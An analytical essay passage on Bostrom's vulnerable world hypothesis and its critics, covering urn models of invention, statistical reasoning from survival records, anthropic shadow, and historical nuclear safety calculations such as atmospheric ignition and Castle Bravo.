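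In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were easier to destroy, and nobody could detect a launch in time. The side that struck first might have come through relatively unharmed, and each would have been tempted to attack for fear that the other was about to. Leaders on both sides could have fully understood the danger and still been unable to correct it, because a country that disarmed alone would have been helpless.

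Decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though everyone accepted that the danger was real and the weapons cost more than ten trillion dollars. In a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, quoted in LessWrong's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell said that "it is not enough to make war rare" and that serious war had to be abolished. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could create a similar problem if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

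In a Type 2b vulnerability, many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that greenhouse gases would warm the earth by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. He concedes that complex life might never have evolved in such a climate, and offers a more realistic version in which industry used far more chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases that trap heat very effectively. Anyone who stopped polluting would bear the whole cost of stopping and make almost no difference. Bostrom suspects that half the world's people would do slight harm of this kind if it saved each of them less than 1 percent of their income.

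Ordinary correction has a better chance here, because the damage accumulates slowly and governments can punish polluters afterward. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs after finding that the gases were destroying the ozone layer. Correction fails if governments cannot agree, or if the damage does not show until it is too late. Bostrom imagines a climate that hardly changes while greenhouse gases build up and then warms abruptly.

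A Type 0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that leads to accidental devastation when people first discover or use it. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but their calculation could contain a mistake, like the one that led weapons scientists to underestimate the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954. In such a case, the disaster is the first sign of the mistake, so nobody recognizes beforehand that the try is critical.

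Bostrom counts a case as Type 0 only if well-coordinated people would also have gone ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. Suppose the builders of the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first. If the test had then ignited the atmosphere, he would classify the disaster as Type 2a, because the builders would have gone ahead out of rivalry.

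So Type 0 may be the only type in which people don't know about the danger. They could understand easy nukes, a safe first strike or runaway warming well and still be unable to stop one another. Deutsch, who attributes all evils to a lack of knowledge, could reply that they don't yet know how to build institutions to solve the problem. That may be true, but they would have to learn how before the damage was done.

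### Devastation is not always permanent

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting more than ten years. Either would be worse than anything in modern history. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of the population, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression.

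People could still recover from such an event. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a larger share of its people, and Rodriguez expects that humanity would survive much heavier losses. The vulnerable world hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever caused an irrecoverable error.

Bostrom set the threshold this low because he wanted to know when the dangers of the present world order would justify drastic changes to it. Someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a region, even if humanity would survive. He also describes a stronger, existential version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanent damage to its future. He does not pursue this version, and evidence for the standard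 hypothesis does not establish it.

In the easy nukes scenario, repeated devastation could add up to permanent loss. After a collapse, people might remember how to make the bomb, or their descendants might rediscover it once they studied nuclear physics again. Each time a civilization recovered far enough to make glass and generate electricity, somebody could destroy it. If this went on indefinitely, humanity would survive but never advance beyond that point. The series of collapses would then be an existential catastrophe, even though each one was recoverable. This conclusion holds only if no later civilization would find a defense or build better institutions, even with the ruins of the last one as a warning.

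Bostrom describes four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world. The first is to restrict technological development. He thinks stopping it everywhere would be unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, so at best people could slow the most dangerous work and speed up protective work. The second is to change human motives so that fewer people would cause catastrophic damage. The third is for states to develop policing effective enough to stop almost any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction. The fourth is for countries to create global governance strong enough to prevent the most dangerous conflicts and make every state do its part. He expects only limited help from the first two and thinks general protection would require both of the last two.

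### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen proposes an opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make it nearly inevitable "that civilization will be extinguished", even if they remain in the semi-anarchic default condition. He writes that he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts treat it as too obvious to need an argument.

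Nielsen regards the two hypotheses as positions on a continuum and intentionally did not make them exact opposites. Both could be true, because Bostrom's is about devastation and Nielsen's is about extinction. Technology would then eventually lead to terrible disasters but would be very unlikely to make extinction nearly inevitable. Someone could also accept neither, for example by thinking there is an even chance that people will ever discover something that makes extinction nearly inevitable.

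The main evidence for a friendly world is that no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its inventions. Bostrom replies that this was luck. The philosopher and astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that luck is hard to prove. Historians know a great deal about the Cold War, but even there the experts Bostrom cites disagree about how likely nuclear war was. One 2013 estimate is that the superpowers had a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding it, while other scholars think the risk was always very low.

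Another argument is that if anyone could easily set off a global catastrophe, one would already have happened by chance during the earth's long history. Nielsen answers that natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. Someone who understands the physics can aim directly for an arrangement that would never have arisen naturally.

Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sands are grains of magnesium, each with a thin, unreactive coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen this releases. Once the inhabitants learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could start a fire that spreads across the sands and consumes everything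 in its path. He has done only a few basic checks of the chemistry.

If the first chemist to try the method had no idea what would happen, the fire would be a Type 0 disaster. If chemists predicted the fire and the method became widely known, the planet would have a Type 1 vulnerability. Either way, its inhabitants could live in a vulnerable world for thousands of years without suspecting it. This possibility gives us good reason not to be confident that our own world is friendly, but no reason to think that Earth has an equivalent of the magnesium sands. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. We can use surprises such as nuclear weapons to judge it more or less plausible, but we cannot infer from them how many more such surprises there are.

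### Whether defensive technology could answer a black ball

How dangerous an invention is depends partly on what else people have invented. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Bostrom likewise says that people can close a vulnerability by finding an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* uses this point to defend rapid progress. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could protect people against an engineered germ, and better materials could protect buildings against explosions. Growing wealth would also make safety easier to afford. If every dangerous technology has such an antidote, people should want to discover many things at once. Suppose only two inventions remain, a weapon and its antidote. If people make them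 one at a time in random order, half the time they will face the weapon without the antidote, which can't happen if they make both together.

Faster progress would also shorten the wait between a new weapon and its antidote. If the weapon creates a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and the antidote arrives after 50 years, the total risk is about 40 percent. If progress is twice as fast and the antidote arrives after 25 years, the total risk is about 22 percent. But new weapons would also arrive twice as fast, so a century would contain twice as many dangerous periods, each half as long, and the risk in that century could stay about the same. Faster progress reduces the overall risk by reaching a safe level of technology sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, provided that such a level exists.

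*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* infers that every dangerous technology must have an antidote, but the inference rests on a disputed assumption. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons, and that destruction might keep the advantage even after people have developed nearly everything they can. The essay's other reason is that harmless inventions outnumber black balls by perhaps 500 million to one. Many of those inventions might turn out to be useful, but the ratio does not show that any of them would stop a particular weapon.

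An antidote also has to reach people in time. An attacker needs to release a germ only once, and even if scientists designed a vaccine that same day, factories would need months to produce it. Defenses would help most against slow or foreseen dangers. They would help little in a Type 0 disaster, unless people happened to have the right protection already.

The strongest historical example of a protective technology is the missile submarine. It made a first strike less attractive by ensuring that the victim could retaliate, though it could not stop a nuclear explosion. Submarines also carried weapons capable of killing millions, so whether they made the world safer overall depends on how reliably they deterred war. It can be hard to tell, even afterward, whether an invention is protective.

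### Who would want to destroy civilization

Ćirković proposes mapping future technologies and questions how Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual. He argues that it is not a fixed group, so researchers should ask what leads people to join it. He thinks totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the earth. If he is right, opposing totalitarian movements would make Type 1 disasters less likely, while oppressive surveillance could create some of the attackers it was meant to catch.

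A novel can suggest this explanation but cannot show how often it applies. Another character in the same book turns against humanity because of radical environmentalism. Bostrom mentions a real cult, Aum Shinrikyo, which arose in democratic Japan and sought weapons of mass destruction. Ćirković might count the cult's doctrine as totalitarian, since his definition includes ideologies as well as governments, but then opposing totalitarian governments would not be enough.

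Bostrom also thinks that even halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. We have little idea whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization with some future weapon. If one is enough, a world with 4,000 attackers is hardly safer than a world with 8,000. Halving the group makes a difference only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000.

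Motives matter more when few people can use a technology. If each person with access has a one in a million chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of 5,000 laboratory workers will do so is about 0.5 percent. With ten million users, it is over 99.99 percent. Bostrom therefore thinks that screening laboratory workers could reduce the danger for a few years, while others prepared for the technology to become easy to use.

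### The fragile world

Manheim suggests that a world could be vulnerable even without a black ball. Each invention might be useful and fairly safe, but together they could form a system in which one failure leads to many others. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will become almost certain. He regards this as an addition to Bostrom's types of vulnerable world.

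He starts with a system that needs every one of its parts. If there are N parts that fail independently, with probabilities F₁ to F_N, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × ... × (1 − F_N).

An old-fashioned farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the farm had about a 3 percent chance of failing. A modern farm also depends on satellites, computer chips, remote servers and much else. If it needed 100 such things, each with the same 1 percent chance, the farm's chance of failing would be 63 percent. But if each of the 100 had an equally reliable, independent backup, the farm's chance of failing would fall to about 1 percent. Complexity is therefore dangerous only if people add too few backups or the backups can fail together.

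Manheim gives reasons to expect both problems. Backups cost money, and a firm has little reason to pay to protect the rest of the economy from its own collapse. Suppliers that look independent may also share a hidden weakness. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against shortages, but when the 2011 tsunami shut down a factory in Japan, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it.

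His argument also raises a difficulty for trial and error that Bostrom's types do not. Correcting small mistakes may allow a much larger one to develop. Firms correct the failures they notice, so failures become less frequent. Meanwhile, systems grow more complicated, firms scrap old equipment, and the people who knew the old methods retire. When a serious failure occurs, society may be several steps past its last safe arrangement and unable to return to it.

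Manheim acknowledges that the hypothesis would be false if new technology in every critical system began to favor resilience over efficiency, if people became rich enough to afford ample backups, or if they learned to foresee nearly all failures. Engineers have already built computer networks that survive the loss of many parts, though he replies that the engineers designed them for the faults they expected. The earlier examples make a very large failure plausible but not almost certain, because people might change course after several damaging failures.

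A complete collapse of this kind might not be permanent either, because the one to two billion subsistence farmers whom Rodriguez counts can grow food without satellites or remote servers. Collapse would be more dangerous if those farmers had adopted the same fragile systems as everyone else. Better policing would not prevent it, since nobody in Manheim's scenario has to intend harm. He recommends that researchers look for hidden dependencies and that society invest more in technologies that make its systems resilient.

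## Whether discovery is like drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom's urn makes the vulnerable world hypothesis easy to grasp, but it may also make it seem more likely than it is. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, one of them black, and people draw balls without putting any back. They have a 50 percent chance of drawing the black ball in the first half a million draws, and they are certain to draw it if they empty the urn. Anyone who pictures invention this way will expect a civilization that keeps inventing to meet disaster eventually, unless its urn contains no black balls.

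The picture assumes that each ball has its color before anyone reaches into the urn, and that nobody can tell the color until the ball is out. It also assumes that people draw more or less at random, cannot return what they have drawn, and will reach every ball if they go on long enough. Bostrom acknowledges that the image has important limitations and suggests several amendments. His exact definition of the hypothesis mentions only a set of capabilities that people will at some point attain, so it could be true even if invention is nothing like drawing from an urn. But its supporters would then need another reason to expect a black ball.

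### Whether the colors are fixed

The danger of an invention depends on its circumstances, unlike the color of a ball in an urn. Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics and the existing level of technology determined whether there was an easy way to cause mass destruction, but he now considers this too simple. Whether a particular germ can start a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems can already make antibodies against it.

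An invention can also have different colors for different societies. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions that let armies cross oceans were in effect a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although they did not destroy Europe.

Earlier inventions can change the color of later ones. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that if people had found a defense against nuclear explosions before they found easy nukes, easy nukes would not have been a black ball. A ball can also darken after people have drawn it. According to Nielsen, the weapons designer Ted Taylor thought it would be quite simple to build a crude nuclear bomb with enough plutonium. This knowledge is much less dangerous than it might be because plutonium is so hard to obtain, but an easy way to make plutonium would make it far more dangerous.

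Deutsch's philosophy suggests a more basic objection. He thinks people create knowledge by guessing and criticizing, whereas an urn already contains everything that will ever come out of it. On his view, the effects of a future invention depend on what else people will know, including what they learn in response to it. So there may be no fact today about how many black balls remain.

The objection is persuasive about an invention's consequences, but less so about the physics. If an electric current through metal and glass could set off a nuclear explosion, this would have been true long before anyone tried it. Whether it would have devastated civilization depends on the defenses and institutions people had by the time they found out. So an invention's color depends on when people make it. That undermines the inference that the urn already contains a black ball, but people could still make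 an invention at a time when it is black, and a defense found ten years later might come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Differential technological development

If people had no clue to a ball's color before drawing it, they could not choose which balls to draw. Bostrom admits that a policy he recommends, differential technological development, would then make no sense. The policy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. To allow for the policy, he suggests that the balls have different textures and that texture is correlated with color.

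Even an imperfect correlation could help a great deal. Suppose one ball in a thousand is black, and that 90 percent of the black balls but only 10 percent of the others feel rough. People who draw only smooth balls give up about a tenth of the harmless inventions, but the chance that any one draw is black falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. Over a thousand draws, their chance of drawing a black ball falls from 63 percent to 11 percent. If they go on drawing forever, they will still draw one, unless they get better at judging textures.

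Bostrom thinks it is fairly obvious in advance whether some research is likely to be harmful or helpful. He advises scientists not to work on biological weapons, or on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build. He would encourage work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programs.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that people can often judge a technology's immediate effects but doubts that they can judge its distant ones. If a nuclear war killed billions, quantum mechanics would turn out to have been a black ball, though nobody could have predicted this when physicists were developing it. Research into cheaper vaccines might also make it easier to produce germs. Bostrom allows for such connections by imagining strings between the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along.

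The essay also argues that governments may slow down the wrong people. Companies that want to make fuel for power stations would probably obey a ban on laser enrichment, whereas North Korea would not. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would stop a determined government, but it might still delay one by leaving it less published research to learn from.

Scientists sometimes defend dangerous research by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if their work did not bring the discovery forward, it would be a waste of time and money. Delaying a discovery can also reduce risk. If a new weapon creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month until a defense arrives on a fixed date, delaying the weapon by six months avoids a risk of almost 6 percent.

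Such a delay is hard to arrange because many people are drawing from the urn, which is another of Bostrom's amendments. Suppose a hundred laboratories want to benefit humanity, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be worthwhile. The chance that at least one will go ahead is about 63 percent. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. Having more laboratories is not always worse, since they can also discover defenses sooner, but a policy that relies on each laboratory's judgment is only as safe as the least cautious laboratory.

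Profit may also give companies too little incentive to make technology safe, since the benefits of safety go largely to people who have not paid for it. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, and mentions a tax on dangers from AI, similar to a carbon tax.

Finally, how much choice people have depends on the shape of the urn. Bostrom imagines it as a tube, because some technologies must come before others. No society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. If the tube is wide, people can reach around a suspicious ball to the ones behind it, but in a narrow tube they may have to choose between drawing that ball and stopping altogether.

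### Whether people draw at random and can put nothing back

Directed research can find a dangerous design much sooner than chance would, so Nielsen takes little comfort from the fact that none has arisen naturally. Some people will want to look for such designs. Nielsen quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who called "the glitter of nuclear weapons" irresistible to a scientist, and admits to being similarly drawn to the question of whether there are easy ways to cause mass destruction. Understanding can also help people avoid a danger, as with the smooth and rough balls. Assuming random draws may therefore make the risk look either too low or too high.

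People usually cannot put a ball back in the urn, in the sense of erasing the knowledge, but they can often stop using it. Governments have banned leaded gasoline and asbestos, although anyone can still read how to produce and use them. Such bans work when a technology does harm only if a large industry uses it. They would not work for easy nukes, which a few people could use in secret. Bostrom notes that even then a vulnerability could close if people lost the ability to make the weapon, though finished bombs might outlast the skills needed to make them.

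People can also try to keep a discovery secret. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish work on nuclear fission, but others refused because they wanted credit or believed in open science. Bostrom thinks most attempts at scientific secrecy have failed, but points out that we would probably not hear about the ones that succeeded.

### Urns that fill up as people draw

The assumption that people eventually reach every ball is hard to judge if each invention makes others possible. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for things one step away from what already exists. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) builds this idea into an urn model. Drawing a ball in this model means using or encountering something, whether or not it is new, so each ball goes back in the urn after it is drawn.

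The urn begins with balls that each have a different color, used only to tell one thing from another. After each draw, the ball goes back with ρ extra copies, because people tend to reuse familiar things. If nobody has drawn that color before, ν + 1 balls in new colors also go in, representing what the novelty has made possible.

Suppose ρ is 2 and ν is 1, and the urn starts with one ball for fire and one for clay. Someone draws clay and puts it back with two more copies. Because clay was new, they also add balls for pots and bricks. The urn now holds six balls, and three of them (fire, pots and bricks) represent things nobody has drawn, so the next draw has a 50 percent chance of being a novelty. If it is pots, they add two more copies of pots, along with balls for glazes and ovens. Four of the ten balls are now undrawn, so the chance of another novelty is 40 percent. The chance has fallen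 even though there are more things left to discover, because the number of balls for familiar things has grown faster.

Later novelties are also harder to predict. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion into the adjacent possible* (2018) compares this to a child learning to talk. The child's first word is fairly easy to guess, but the hundredth is much harder, because each new word brings others within reach.

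Tria and colleagues show that after a large number of draws N, the number of different items drawn grows like N^(ν/ρ) if ρ is larger than ν, and in direct proportion to N if ν is larger. They compared the model with records of words in books, songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia and tags on web pages. In all of these, the number of different items grew with an exponent between 0.45 and 0.78, so novelties became rarer over time, and one novelty tended to lead to related ones. Tria and colleagues only speculate that technology behaves the same way.

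Their model does not include danger, but we can add it by supposing that each new thing has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a black ball in Bostrom's sense. The table compares two versions of their urn with an older one devised by Hoppe. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains that in Hoppe's urn, all new colors come from a single special ball, and one novelty does not make another more likely. The figures are approximate and hold if the special ball is as likely to be drawn as any other ball.

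| Urn | New things in 1 million draws | Chance of a black ball | New things in 100 million draws | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppe's urn | 14 | 0.1% | 19 | 0.2% |
| Triggering urn, ν = 1 and ρ = 2 | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 63% |
| Triggering urn, ν = 2 and ρ = 1 | 333,000 | practically 100% | 33 million | practically 100% |

The speed of discovery greatly affects how soon people meet a black ball. But in all three urns the number of new things grows without limit, so a black ball will certainly turn up eventually. In the first two, new things become rarer and the risk of each draw keeps falling, but too slowly for the total risk to stay finite.

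As with the hazards of successive centuries, the result changes only if new discoveries become safer quickly enough. If the nth discovery's chance of being black is 10 percent divided by n², people have an 84 percent chance of never drawing a black ball. Better defenses might make discoveries safer at such a rate, but the model gives no reason to expect that they will, and no estimate of how quickly.

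The model does support the assumption that people reach every ball, because each ball that enters the triggering urn will eventually come out, even though the urn never empties. But this may take a very long time. With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, a ball still undrawn after 1,000 draws has a 10 percent chance of remaining undrawn after 100,000.

### More combinations than anyone can try

In another model, people will probably never reach most of the possibilities. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, like plants bred by crossing existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of a hundred ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are useful, people gain 49 new ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried. A few rounds later, there are 153 million untried pairs. If each cost a million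 dollars to test, the entire output of the American economy in 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests. Weitzman concludes that growth is limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn them into something usable.

Suppose that exactly one of the 153 million pairs is black, and that people test 21 million pairs a year, chosen at random. They have a 14 percent chance of testing the black pair in the first year. By the second year, their successful tests have given them 210,000 new ideas, which raises the number of untried pairs to about 26 billion. Their chance of testing the black pair that year is less than 0.1 percent, and it keeps falling. If they miss the pair in the first year, they have only about a 1 in 700 chance of ever testing it.

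This protects people only if black balls, the dangerous combinations, are isolated exceptions rather than a steady proportion of everything people could make. If one in every 100 million pairs were black, people running 21 million tests a year would find one about every five years, however many pairs remained untried.

Researchers also do not choose combinations at random. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model by the economist Charles I. Jones in which people can sort through the possibilities cheaply and spend money only on the promising ones. An enormous number of useless combinations would then offer little protection against a weapon that somebody had good reason to look for, but more against an accident that depended on an unusual combination nobody had reason to try.

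### What a clean record can show

If nobody can examine the urn directly, the main statistical evidence is that people have drawn many balls and none has destroyed civilization. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for learning from such records. It begins by treating every possible proportion of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely. After n draws without a black ball, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). The chance of drawing m more without a black ball is

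(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If each of the 80 years since the invention of nuclear weapons counts as a draw, the chance of disaster next year is 1 in 82, or 1.2 percent. The chance of another 80 years without one is 81/161, or about 50 percent. If each invention counts as a draw and there have been 500 million, the chance that the next is black is about 1 in 500 million, but the chance of another 500 million harmless inventions is still about 50 percent. By this rule, a clean record has roughly even odds of lasting as long again.

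Those odds are less comforting if people are inventing things faster than before. If the next century produced ten times as many inventions as all of history, Laplace's rule would give only a 9 percent chance that none of them was black. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) describe a model in which people combine existing goods to make new ones, and a very long period of slow change leads, with probability 1, to a sudden explosion of technology. They use it to explain the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, we may be able to infer little about the number of future draws from thousands of years of slow change.

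The rule also depends heavily on its starting assumption. It spreads probability evenly over all proportions of black balls, so it gives no weight to the possibility that the urn contains none. Somebody could instead give this possibility a 50 percent chance at the start and treat the other proportions as Laplace did. After 80 clean years, that person should be 98.8 percent sure that there are no black balls, and should put the chance of disaster in the next 80 years at about 0.6 percent, compared with 50 percent under Laplace's rule. The record is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumptions. Both calculations also assume that future draws will be like past ones, which may not be true if the colors change and people learn where to look.

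History also includes disasters at smaller scales. Bostrom cites Jared Diamond's account of the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, who cut down their forests before their societies declined. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reports that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, not far below Bostrom's 15 percent threshold for devastation.

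### Whether survivors see a biased record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record is misleading for another reason. People can look back only on histories that allowed them to exist, so they will systematically underestimate how often catastrophes destroy observers.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that only a tenth of civilizations survive, about 500 civilizations would escape it and about 50 of the other 500 would survive it. Only about 9 percent of these 550 remaining civilizations would find such a catastrophe in their past, although it struck half of all the planets. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no remaining civilization would find one in its past.

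In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas accepts that we could never discover such an event in our own past but denies that this biases our estimates. Toby Crisford reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post that he labeled "extremely uncertain".

The dispute depends partly on whether our survival counts as evidence. Suppose that either half of all planets suffer a catastrophe that kills everyone, or only 1 percent do. A planet's chance of surviving is 50 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second, so if we count our survival as evidence, it favors the lower risk by about two to one, and there is no bias to correct. If we instead take our survival for granted, the absence of such a catastrophe in our past is not evidence about the risk, because every surviving civilization has avoided one, whether the risk is high or low.

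It seems more reasonable to count survival as some evidence of safety. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and all of them miss. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Even so, we cannot conclude from survival that the risk was low if we had strong reasons to think it was high.

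The dispute matters less for the standard vulnerable world hypothesis than for the existential version, which concerns disasters that would leave few observers or none. Selection effects would seriously distort the record only for disasters of that kind. An event that killed 15 percent of the world's people would leave plenty of survivors to record it.

### Natural risks and new ones

The clean record is most informative about natural dangers, because people have faced them for so long. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it to estimate limits on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019). Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been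 about 10 percent. They conclude that the risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. The longer history of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000, the figure Rodriguez used in her work on recovery.

They also think selection effects are unlikely to change these bounds much. One check is to look at other species, whose extinction we could have discovered. Typical extinction rates for mammals are consistent with their estimates.

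The argument works even for natural dangers nobody has thought of, since our ancestors were exposed to those too. But they were not exposed to nuclear weapons or engineered germs. Nuclear weapons have existed for so short a time that even if the chance of catastrophe had been about 1 in 35 each year, we would have had a 10 percent chance of avoiding one until now. A technology invented tomorrow has no record at all, and the survival of earlier people is evidence of its safety only to the extent that it resembles something they survived.

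## Whether fatal errors can be found without committing them

Even when a technology is too new to have a record, people can look for mistakes in the ideas behind it before they act on those ideas. This is probably the best reply to the claim that nobody can learn from a fatal error, but its strength depends on how reliably people find the mistakes. Nuclear weapons scientists made one famous calculation that was right and another that was badly wrong.

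### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, was interested in using the heat of a uranium explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei in a bomb. He realized that the same heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which is mostly nitrogen, and that the reaction might then spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Compton said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton considered the question one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate laboratory.

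Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, was much less worried. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and without them a runaway reaction looked extremely unlikely. But James Conant, one of the project's leaders, still had the idea in mind at the first test in July 1945. He expected a brief flash, and when the light filled the sky for several seconds, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

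Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The Polish physics institute IF PAN dates it to April 1946, nine months after the first test, so those who approved the test must have relied on earlier calculations.

The report compares the energy that nitrogen reactions would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists assumed a rate they thought was too high. They also assumed that all the energy released would stay in the heated air. Even so, the calculated losses were always larger. The margin was narrowest at about a hundred billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained.

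To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have needed to use up about 1,500 tons of uranium or plutonium, even if all its energy had gone into the air. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The report adds that in so much hot air, collisions between electrons and light would remove still more energy. The three physicists nevertheless recommended further work, because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

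### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, and thought it might be from 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed more. Fallout reached inhabited islands downwind and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

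Two calculations are far too few to show how often physicists get such things wrong. But Castle Bravo shows that able people can make a large mistake in a well-developed science, even when they know that lives depend on the answer. The mistake concerned a similar question, how much certain nuclei would react. The designers underestimated the explosion by a factor of 2.5, an error that would have exceeded the narrowest margin in the report on atmospheric ignition.

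The report's conclusion was still much safer to rely on than the prediction for Bravo. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so any reaction they overlooked would make the explosion bigger than they expected. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that the air would not ignite, so they could exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. A mistake about nitrogen would not alone have proved them wrong, because no bomb they were considering could have heated enough air to the temperature at which the margin was narrow. But they could not rule out a process nobody had imagined, and they admitted that some more complicated kind of burning might conceivably sustain itself.

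### When the argument may be wrong

A safety calculation tells people how likely a disaster is if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when the calculated risk is tiny, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the argument contains a mistake. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

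Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers find it convincing, but they think there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The probability that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. Together they come to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. The total would be almost the same if the report's estimate were one in a trillion.

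*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a real case, in which some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had helped to write a published safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40), but nobody could be anywhere near that sure that an argument had no mistake in it.

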